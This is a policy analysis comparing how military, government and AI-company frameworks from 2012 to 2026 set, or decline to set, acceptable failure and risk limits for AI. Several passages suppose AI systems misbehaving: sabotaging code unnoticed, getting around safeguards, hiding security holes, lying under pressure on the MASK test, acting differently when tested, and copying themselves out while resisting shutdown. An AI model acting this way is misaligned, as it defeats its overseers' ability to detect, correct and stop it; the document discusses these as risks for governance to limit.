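In February 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for AI in offices and in combat. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be reliable, an AI system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. To be governable, it must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to turn it off if it shows "unintended behavior".

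These principles apply to systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, such as the file-deleting agent described earlier. The official in charge would have to test it on defined tasks and keep a way to turn it off. But the principles don't specify whether an agent that deletes the wrong file once in 500 tasks is reliable, or after how many wrong deletions someone should turn it off.

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged the principles "not quite sufficient" to guide everything from development to operations. The Pentagon followed the principles in June 2022 with a 47-page plan, the responsible AI pathway. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reported that officials across the department had a year to send its chief AI officer their best practices, failure modes and strategies for reducing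 risk. Collecting failures is a necessary step toward limiting them, but the pathway set no maximum acceptable failure rate.

The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation (S&I) Pathway* (2022) claims that a shared framework reduces "uncertainty and hesitancy" and "enables us to move faster". A program manager who knows which tests a system must pass can start on them immediately, without worrying that somebody will object a week before fielding. The 2026 memo, by contrast, treats safety and speed as competing goals. The 2022 argument is plausible, but it works best when the tests are definite. A manager who has to show "appropriate" judgment or "sufficient" confidence may be just as hesitant as before.

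### What NSM-25 prohibited

On October 24, 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). Biden (2024) warned that without "responsible speed" the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". He also ordered officials to identify and prohibit AI activities that posed "unacceptable levels of risk".

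The resulting list is in the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum
- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights
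- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer, or unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone

Three other prohibitions were conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates. They could infer people's emotions only for a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of staff who had consented. Any intelligence they circulated that was based solely on AI output had to carry a clear warning to readers.

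The framework prohibited replacing the human in a nuclear decision with an AI system, even one that had never made a mistake. But it set no limit on how many false alarms an AI system could send that human. Such a limit would be a tolerance, which permits a use but restricts how often it may go wrong. For an AI system that warns of missile attacks, a tolerance might be one false alarm every 50 years.

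Prohibitions are easier to check, since an inspector only has to see whether an agency is doing the forbidden thing. But these prohibitions applied to what an agency intended. If an AI agent started tracking protesters without being told to, the agency could argue that this was never its purpose. Misbehavior is by definition something the operator did not intend, so a ban on purposes does little to limit it.

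For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to test the system in a realistic context and compare its benefits with its risks. They were not supposed to use the AI unless the benefits "meaningfully" outweighed the unmitigated risks. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to justify the waiver in writing and report it to the head of the department within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers every year, which would have shown outsiders roughly how often agencies put operations ahead of safeguards. Autonomous weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09. The US government repealed NSM-25 in 2026.

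### Britain's levels of approval

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, rejects a list of forbidden systems because compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that some ideas might be impossible to carry out safely but considers it "much more likely" that developers could find a safe way.

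JSP 936 declines to provide a "dependability scale". Confidence in a system must instead match the reliance people place on it, and the officials responsible for the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough. However, every project must set performance targets for the conditions in which its AI will operate. Developers must then show that the AI meets those targets, with a level of confidence that reflects the danger of failure. A British project can therefore have a numerical limit even though the general policy has none.

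When AI replaces a person or older software, the project team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may ask that the AI be "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as good overall. Suppose human analysts mislabel 4 in 100 vehicles in aerial photographs and an AI system mislabels 3 in 100. The AI is better overall, but it could still get more people killed if the analysts mostly confuse two kinds of truck while the AI mistakes ambulances for armored vehicles. The team would need separate targets for the most dangerous errors.

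The person or body that must approve a project depends on its residual risk:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases ministers |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defense, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organization responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

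Staff combine likelihood and impact to get the rating, assuming that safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If the safeguards are weaker than staff believe, a project that should go to the second permanent secretary may be approved by someone much more junior.

JSP 936 has the firmest stopping rule of these documents. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the ministry must halt development or deployment until people can manage the risk. NIST's guidance is nearly identical but uses "should", while JSP 936 uses "must", which is compulsory in a British directive. Staff must also take a system out of use if it behaves "outside the acceptable bounds", a rule that is workable when the project has defined those bounds.

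Other passages are more flexible. The ministry described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and told teams that could not yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. It also accepted that ethical risks sometimes require "trade-offs with operational effectiveness", which a senior official in each organization must manage. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that JSP 936 calls for teams to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate". The frequency matters because an AI system that did well in testing can fail six months later when the enemy or the data has changed.

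### NATO and China

NATO's 2021 AI strategy set out six principles for responsible use, and the 2024 revision kept them. They closely follow the Pentagon's five, with lawfulness as a separate principle. Members agree to test AI within defined uses and to be able to turn it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The strategy sets no acceptable failure rate, which would be much harder for 32 governments to agree on than a principle of reliability. It relies on NATO's own and national procedures for certification, so two allies could follow the same principles and accept very different failure rates.

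In a 2022 working paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, China proposed banning autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that go beyond human expectations. It proposed regulating other autonomous weapons and said people should be able to suspend them at any time.

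If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban covers very little, because a manufacturer could avoid it by adding an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop. The paper is also a negotiating position, not an order to Chinese forces. Like the NATO principles, it sets no acceptable failure rate.

### Checking the documents

The table applies the three questions from the first section: whether an outsider could tell that someone had breached the limit, who may accept the risk, and what must happen if the risk is too high.

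| Document | Could an outsider detect a breach? | Who may accept the risk? | What if the risk is too high? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | Only of specific rules, such as the one on lost communications | Three senior officials, unless the deputy secretary waives their review | They can refuse approval, but no rule requires anyone to withdraw a weapon already in service | Replaced in 2023 |
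| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Congress can learn of waivers but has no failure limit to check | As in 2012, with slightly different officials | As in 2012, plus monitoring that can lead to new tests | Current in March 2026; the Pentagon ordered a revision that year |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | No | They name no one | People must be able to turn the system off | Apply to weapons through the 2023 directive |
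| NSM-25 framework, 2024 | Of the prohibitions, yes, with access to records | Agencies decide; the chief AI officer may waive safeguards | The agency should not use the AI | Repealed in 2026 |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Yes, if the project's targets are available | Officials at a level that depends on the risk | The ministry must halt the project | In force; due for review by November 2026 |
| NATO principles, 2021 | No | Member governments | People must be able to turn the system off | In force |
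| Chinese working paper, 2022 | Only in extreme cases | It names no one | A ban on the weapon | A proposal |

The 2022 pathway can be judged much as the principles it was meant to put into practice, because its reports on failures went to an official inside the Pentagon. JSP 936 remains important in Britain, where the Ministry of Defence in 2025 called it the "principal policy framework" for AI.

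These documents specify who decides more clearly than they limit what those people may decide. The Pentagon's senior review deserves some credit because three officials with different responsibilities must all agree. NASA had no such requirement the night before the Challenger launch. Congress has also made the process easier to follow by requiring the Pentagon, since 2024, to submit an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

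### Why officials prefer words

In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government defended "appropriate" as a "flexible term" because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, battlefield or task. The same reasoning applies to acceptable failure rates, which would also vary with the weapon, battlefield and task.

Suppose a ship's gun has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting down an airliner carrying 200 people each time it responds to an alarm, which is an average of 0.2 deaths per alarm. In a war where nearly every alarm is a real missile that would otherwise kill 50 sailors on average, the crew should leave the gun on. In peacetime, if the failure rate is the same but only one alarm in 10,000 is real, the gun saves an average of 0.005 lives per alarm and should stay off.

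A weapon's failure rate can also change when the enemy changes tactics. A weapon that rarely attacked the wrong vehicle last year may do so often once the enemy finds a better decoy. Live tests are also expensive, which limits how many testers can run. If they fire a missile 20 times without a failure, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 14%.

Even so, the gun example is a better argument for several limits than for none. The officer needs a number to decide when to turn the gun off, and the Pentagon could set one limit for wartime and another for peacetime. The Walske criteria for nuclear weapons already distinguish between normal storage and accidents. If publishing a limit would help an enemy, officials could classify it and let inspectors with clearance check it. Where live tests are too few to demonstrate a low failure rate, officials could at least record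 how much uncertainty they are accepting.

Some numerical limits on acceptable failure may already exist in procurement contracts. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, describes military procurement as one way states carry out their policy commitments, with steps that include testing and accepting equipment. A contract for a particular weapon can therefore include an acceptable failure rate that would make no sense in a directive covering all weapons. But if the office writing the contract is under pressure to deliver quickly, it has a reason to choose an easy target.

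The strongest objection to undefined adjectives is that they let whoever signs decide the level of risk. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Officials can also raise the tolerated risk without changing the text. Since fiscal 2024, the law has required the defense secretary to tell Congress within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09. But if new officials decide that twice as many unintended engagements are "acceptable", they have not changed the directive and have nothing to report.

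The Pentagon's 2023 directive has the undersecretary for research oversee work to establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it gives no deadline. The 2012 version did not mention this task.

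## 2023 to 2026: civil rules require a limit and leave its level open

Civil authorities went further than the armed forces. Many of their rules require an organization to decide how much risk from an AI system is acceptable, write the decision down and act on it. Very few of the rules set the acceptable level themselves.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for anyone who builds or uses AI, set the pattern for the civil rules that followed. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, organizations should follow any limits that their laws, industry or profession already impose. Where none exist, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

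NIST explains that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the use. A 2% error rate might be fine in a tool that sorts email but intolerable in one that reads breast scans. Methods for measuring risk are also immature. To judge a system that replaces a person, an organization needs to know how often the person made mistakes, and that baseline is hard to establish because AI systems do the work differently.

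NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody has worked out how to specify a risk tolerance. An organization without a tolerance can still list, measure and rank its risks, but it cannot tell when it has reduced them enough. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would leave the passage on risk tolerance as it is.

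### What American agencies must do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, made some of this advice mandatory. Under the Biden administration, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21.

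M-25-21 reserves its safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as rights, health, safety or access to public services. Software that helps decide who gets a disability payment is high-impact, and software that schedules meetings is not. The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards. Everyone else must follow seven minimum practices:

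- test the system before deployment, with realistic outcomes in mind
- complete an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency examines and the person accepting the risk signs
- monitor the system for harmful effects once it is in use
- train its operators
- keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
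- let users and the public submit feedback

None of the seven practices sets a minimum level of performance. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide 200,000 applications a year. If the system wrongly denies 1% of them, 2,000 people lose money they are owed, and at 0.1%, 200 people do. The agency could complete all seven practices at either rate. M-25-21 requires a plan to discontinue a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate.

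The two memos have much in common. These are the changes that matter most for acceptable risk:

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | The agency should not use the AI unless benefits "meaningfully outweigh" risks | The agency documents expected benefits and potential impacts, including those of not using AI, but they need not balance |
| Independent review | The reviewer must check that expected benefits outweigh potential risks | The reviewer identifies concerns or gaps and passes them to the person accepting the risk |
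| Acceptance | The minimum practices ask for no signature | The person accepting the risk signs |
| Pilot projects | Agencies could use them for the last stages of testing | Exempt from the practices if they are small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |

The benefit test in M-24-10 was an acceptance criterion, though a vague one. An agency was not supposed to go ahead if its own assessment showed more harm than good. Under M-25-21, an official can approve the use despite the same assessment. M-25-21 still improves on the earlier memo by attaching a person's name to the decision. It also rightly requires agencies to consider the effects of not using AI, since patients can die while their scans wait to be read.

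But the official who signs off on the risk may have reason to hurry. M-25-21 tells agencies to let their heads delegate risk acceptance so that "swift action is possible", and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the project's results. Chief AI officers decide whether an agency may skip a safeguard, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

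### Waivers and what agencies have published

A chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, after a written risk assessment, on either of two grounds. One is that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall. A hospital might argue this if compliance meant switching off a working suicide-risk alert while it waited for an independent reviewer. The other is that compliance would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, a phrase that also appears in the NSM-25 framework and that neither memo defines. The Biden administration's memo, M-24-10, states both grounds in the same words, though *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the newer standard as more permissive.

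The officer can't delegate the decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. If an agency keeps a system secret, it must still publish how many systems have waivers and how many requirements it waived for each. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* includes a sample justification.

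Few agencies seem to have used the waiver power. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that most did not mention waivers in their lists of AI systems. The Department of Energy, one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

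A shortage of waivers doesn't show that agencies are following all the practices, because an agency can more easily avoid them by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two of Microsoft's Copilot products as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision or action. FedScoop also found that the Department of Health and Human Services had marked just two of nearly 450 uses as high-impact, which is harder to understand.

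The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact AI uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its published entry listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates when FedScoop published its article.

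Government Executive (2026) reported a total of 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Agencies reported completed testing for 45 of the 445, a completed independent review for 37 and an established appeal process for 16, according to a tally in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. About 70% of the entries were blank. Many of these blanks are probably legitimate, because OMB requires answers only for systems in full deployment.

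Even a complete entry reveals little about risk. OMB asks whether an agency has tested a system, and the agency picks an answer from a list. The entry has no field for the error rate the agency found or the highest rate it would accept. A citizen can therefore learn that someone tested the software that rejected their claim, but not whether it wrongly rejects one claim in 1,000 or one in 20.

### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

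The European Union's AI Act (2024) places its main safety duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit or policing. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires them to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

The article does not specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the developer judges first, because the duty falls on it. For most kinds of high-risk system, the developer also certifies its own compliance. A national authority can investigate later, but if it disagrees with the developer, neither can point to a level of acceptable risk set in the law.

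Article 9 comes closest to a numerical limit in its rules on testing, which require developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Suppose a company that sells software for screening job applications decides in advance that the software may wrongly reject at most 3% of qualified applicants. In a test on 1,000 qualified applicants, it rejects 24, or 2.4%. That is below the threshold, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.3%, so the company would need a larger test to be confident of meeting its own limit.

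Setting the threshold beforehand stops the company from running the test and then declaring the result good enough, but the company can still choose 10%. A regulator could object that 10% is inappropriate for a hiring tool, but the law contains no figure to cite in support.

The article also leaves unclear how hard a developer must work to reduce risk. It calls for eliminating or reducing risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Taken literally, this is stricter than Britain's gross-disproportion rule for nuclear plants. A developer can nearly always run another month of tests, so a purely technical standard could keep a useful system off the market indefinitely. The article also mentions an "appropriate balance" in applying its measures, which gives developers an argument for stopping sooner. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using the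 British idea of "as low as reasonably practicable" to help interpret acceptable residual risk.

Companies do not have to comply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

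### The Code of Practice, step by step

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. The AI Act classifies the most capable ones as models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this class. A voluntary code, published in July 2025, gives developers of these models a way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the procedure for accepting risk.

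1. **Identify the risks.** A developer must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others.
2. **Set the criteria.** For each of the four, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do. It may add what the model tends to do, or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached.
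3. **Justify them.** The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the total, is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
4. **Measure.** It tests the model, works through how harm might come about, and estimates the probability and severity of each risk.
5. **Add a safety margin.** The margin must allow for the model improving after the test, for tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and for safeguards that people or the model itself might get around.
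6. **Decide.** The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall it.
7. **Report.** It sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an account of how it reached the decision.

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can sabotage a software project without a human reviewer noticing. The developer decides to accept a success rate of at most 20% with its present safeguards. The model succeeds in 15% of attempts, but people later found ways to raise earlier models' success rates to 1.5 times what the first tests had shown. Applying that factor gives 22.5%, so the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back.

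The safety margin improves on the British and American practice of rating risks on the assumption that safeguards work as intended. The requirement to list conditions that would undermine the justification is also useful. If a developer wrote that its justification depends on reviewers reading every code change, and the reviewers later stop doing so, the developer has to update its report.

Step 2 is the weak point, because another developer could set its limit at 40%, justify the figure at length and release the same model without further work. Companies have defined this criterion very differently. The Code also lets them define tiers by capability alone, so a tier need not correspond to any particular chance of harm.

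CSET's (2025) analysis of the Code acknowledges that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but argues that fixing it in advance prevents them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. That is mostly right, although a developer can still update its criteria between models. It must record how and why they changed, so a regulator reading the record would notice a limit that rises just before each release. The public might not notice, because developers send their full reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and those only in limited circumstances. Signing the Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way.

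### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's law on advanced AI, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and contains figures that look like a risk limit. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

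The figures set how severe an event must be for the law to cover it, but they set no limit on its probability. A model with a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 60 people has an expected toll of six deaths a year, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance has an expected toll of 0.006. A developer could treat both as catastrophic risks under SB 53, and the law does not forbid the release of either model. The terms "foreseeable" and "material" presumably exclude some remote possibilities, but the law does not define either term by a probability.

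The definition also leaves out harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model's errors killed one person in each of 500 hospitals, the 500 deaths would not be a catastrophe in the legal sense, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people.

SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk and explain how it applies them. The developer must then follow its own document, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. California has in effect made the company's limit enforceable without setting one itself. This is better than an unenforceable promise, but it gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

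New York's legislature originally went further. The version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 counted harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of them. Although "unreasonable" is not a number, American courts have long experience with it in negligence cases. One well-known test asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented:

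cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss

A $5 million safeguard that removes a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 billion loss prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so leaving it out is unreasonable. A court could have applied this reasoning to an AI developer, although the two sides would have disputed the 1 in 100 estimate. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

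### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does set a level. Ministers must publish safety principles before self-driving cars can operate under the act. The principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without them.

With this comparison, Parliament does not have to choose an acceptable number of deaths. A car that meets the standard should not expose people to more danger than they already accept from a good driver. The standard rises if human driving improves. It is also stricter than a standard based on the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

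It is harder to check whether self-driving cars are as safe as careful drivers. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles, or about one for every 200 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better than that average, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death. It would need still more to show that they match careful drivers, and nobody keeps separate statistics for those drivers. Regulators will have to rely partly on simulations and on more frequent events, such as minor collisions and hard braking, which may not correlate closely with deaths.

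A faulty software update could affect thousands of cars at once, while a careless driver endangers only the people near one car. Comparing software with human drivers works for the long-run average but does not limit how many people a single mistake may kill.

Some AI risks cannot be measured against human performance. A hospital can check whether software misses more tumors than a radiologist does, but a company deciding how much risk to accept of a model copying itself to outside servers and resisting shutdown has no comparable record of careful and competent people to use as a standard.

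### The White House Accord

The US government has sought voluntary commitments from the companies that build the most advanced models. President Trump issued an executive order on AI on June 2, 2026, and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI in general) with industry on September 29. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

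In accounting, an internal control is a procedure that catches mistakes or fraud, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. An AI company might similarly require someone outside the product team to approve the release of any model that failed a safety test. An auditor can check whether the company followed this rule, but cannot tell whether the test was strict enough unless the standards specify what a model has to achieve to pass.

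### Letting developers choose

Regulators have good reasons to leave the level open. AI changes quickly, and a number written into law can become outdated before anyone amends it. The EU has already had this problem with its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its rules to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. American nuclear regulators had similar trouble, spending years on a limit for large releases of radiation before giving up. Developers also know their models better than officials do, and a badly chosen limit could keep a valuable medical tool from patients while adding little safety.

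Requiring a company to write down a limit has some value even if the company chooses the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. An engineer who worries about a release can then point to a sentence in the company's document, which is more persuasive than general unease.

The developer earns the revenue from an early release, while strangers bear much of the risk. Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks applies here. A company's investors may be comfortable with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, but the patients of a hospital that loses power did not agree to it. Competition makes the problem worse. If one developer sets its limit at 20% on the sabotage test and its rival chooses 40%, the rival can release first, and the stricter company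 loses customers. A common limit would remove that disadvantage.

Most arguments for flexibility support revising limits often and setting different limits for different uses more than they support letting each company choose its own. Aviation regulators set the tolerable failure rate and let manufacturers decide how to design the aircraft. An AI regulator could do the same where measurement is good enough, and give each limit an expiry date so that it has to be reconsidered. Hiring software would be a reasonable place to start, since testers can count thousands of wrongly rejected applicants. The European Commission has until December 2027, when Article 9 begins to apply to such software, to publish the error rates it would consider appropriate.

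## 2023 to 2026: AI companies set thresholds, then revise them

AI companies began choosing their own limits before any law required it. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did not state how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it stopped. It made a conditional commitment instead, which worked roughly like this:

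1. Anthropic names an ability that would be dangerous without better safeguards, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. It describes in advance the safeguards that a model with this ability would need.
3. It tests its models regularly, and again after any large increase in the computing power used to train them.
4. If a model has the ability, the safeguards come first. If Anthropic can't provide them in time, it pauses training or delays the release.

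*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research center, says Anthropic chose the safeguards to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". The company grouped them into AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

Anthropic found the scheme hard to follow exactly, and its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists several ways it fell short in the first year. One minor lapse was finishing a round of tests three days late. A more serious one was that, in one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the required safety buffer, which was meant to give early warning by a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Its methods could not confidently predict that far ahead, so it relied on observation and "rough predictions". Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal.

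### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, many leading developers similarly agreed to each publish their own thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Britain expresses a similar idea as a number, limiting the risk of death for members of the public near a large industrial plant to 1 in 10,000 a year. The Seoul signatories did not have to give a number, and each company decides for itself what risk it considers intolerable.

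Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that did not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed nor published a framework.

### Why an ability is not a probability

Most of the published thresholds describe what a model can do. Two AI agents could cross the same capability threshold because each can hide a security hole in a program so well that an expert reviewer misses it. If agent A tries this once in 10 million tasks and agent B once in 10 billion, and a company gives each agent a million tasks a day, A will make an attempt about every 10 days and B about every 27 years.

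Capability thresholds still have advantages. If an agent cannot hide a security hole, it cannot do harm that way, and the company does not need to know how often it would try. Testers also need far fewer tasks to check for an ability than to show that an agent almost never uses it.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the company must decide whether its safeguards are good enough, which requires some idea of how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, required ASL-3 safeguards to make it "highly unlikely" that realistic attackers could "consistently" extract seriously dangerous help, but it gave no number for either term.

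### xAI's two numbers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did publish numbers. In a risk management framework dated August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model:

- a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK
- an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. For example, a model is dishonest if it first correctly states that a company's batteries caught fire in testing, then denies it when told to act as the company's press officer and reassure a journalist. A model that wrongly believes the batteries are safe, and consistently says so, is inaccurate but honest.

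A limit of one in two seems very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. But the testers deliberately push the model to lie, so a rate of 49% on MASK does not mean that Grok lies in half of its ordinary conversations. This also makes the limit hard to interpret, because nobody can convert a MASK score into a number of harmful lies per million conversations.

MASK was also the only numerical criterion xAI gave for loss of control, which covers much more than lying. A model could be honest and still delete files without permission. xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

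The limit on restricted questions is stricter, though it concerns deliberate misuse more than misbehavior. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one. But the attempts would not be independent in practice, because a filter that blocks a question once will often block it again.

The two numbers had faults, but readers could see from them what xAI would accept. The MASK limit had another merit, which is that the test measures what a model tends to do. MASK is also public, so an outsider with access to Grok could run it and compare the result with the limit. xAI (2025) kept both figures in the version of December 30, 2025.

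The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 omits both limits and sets no other numerical risk limit. xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", after allowing for a margin of safety. It also says that xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting any remaining risk, but the framework contains no risk tiers. The sentence about risk tiers and the one before it in xAI's framework are word-for-word the same as two sentences in a framework that OpenAI published a month earlier.

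The new framework is better in some respects. It covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of each risk. xAI may still use numerical limits internally. But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change these documents, found no public explanation from xAI for this revision or its three earlier ones.

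### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The 2025 version has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches Critical, it will halt further development until it has suitable safeguards. Its definition of severe harm covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

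The 2025 version also introduced a competitor clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause much narrower than permission to copy a rival. However, OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and being "more protective" than a company with no safeguards is a low standard.

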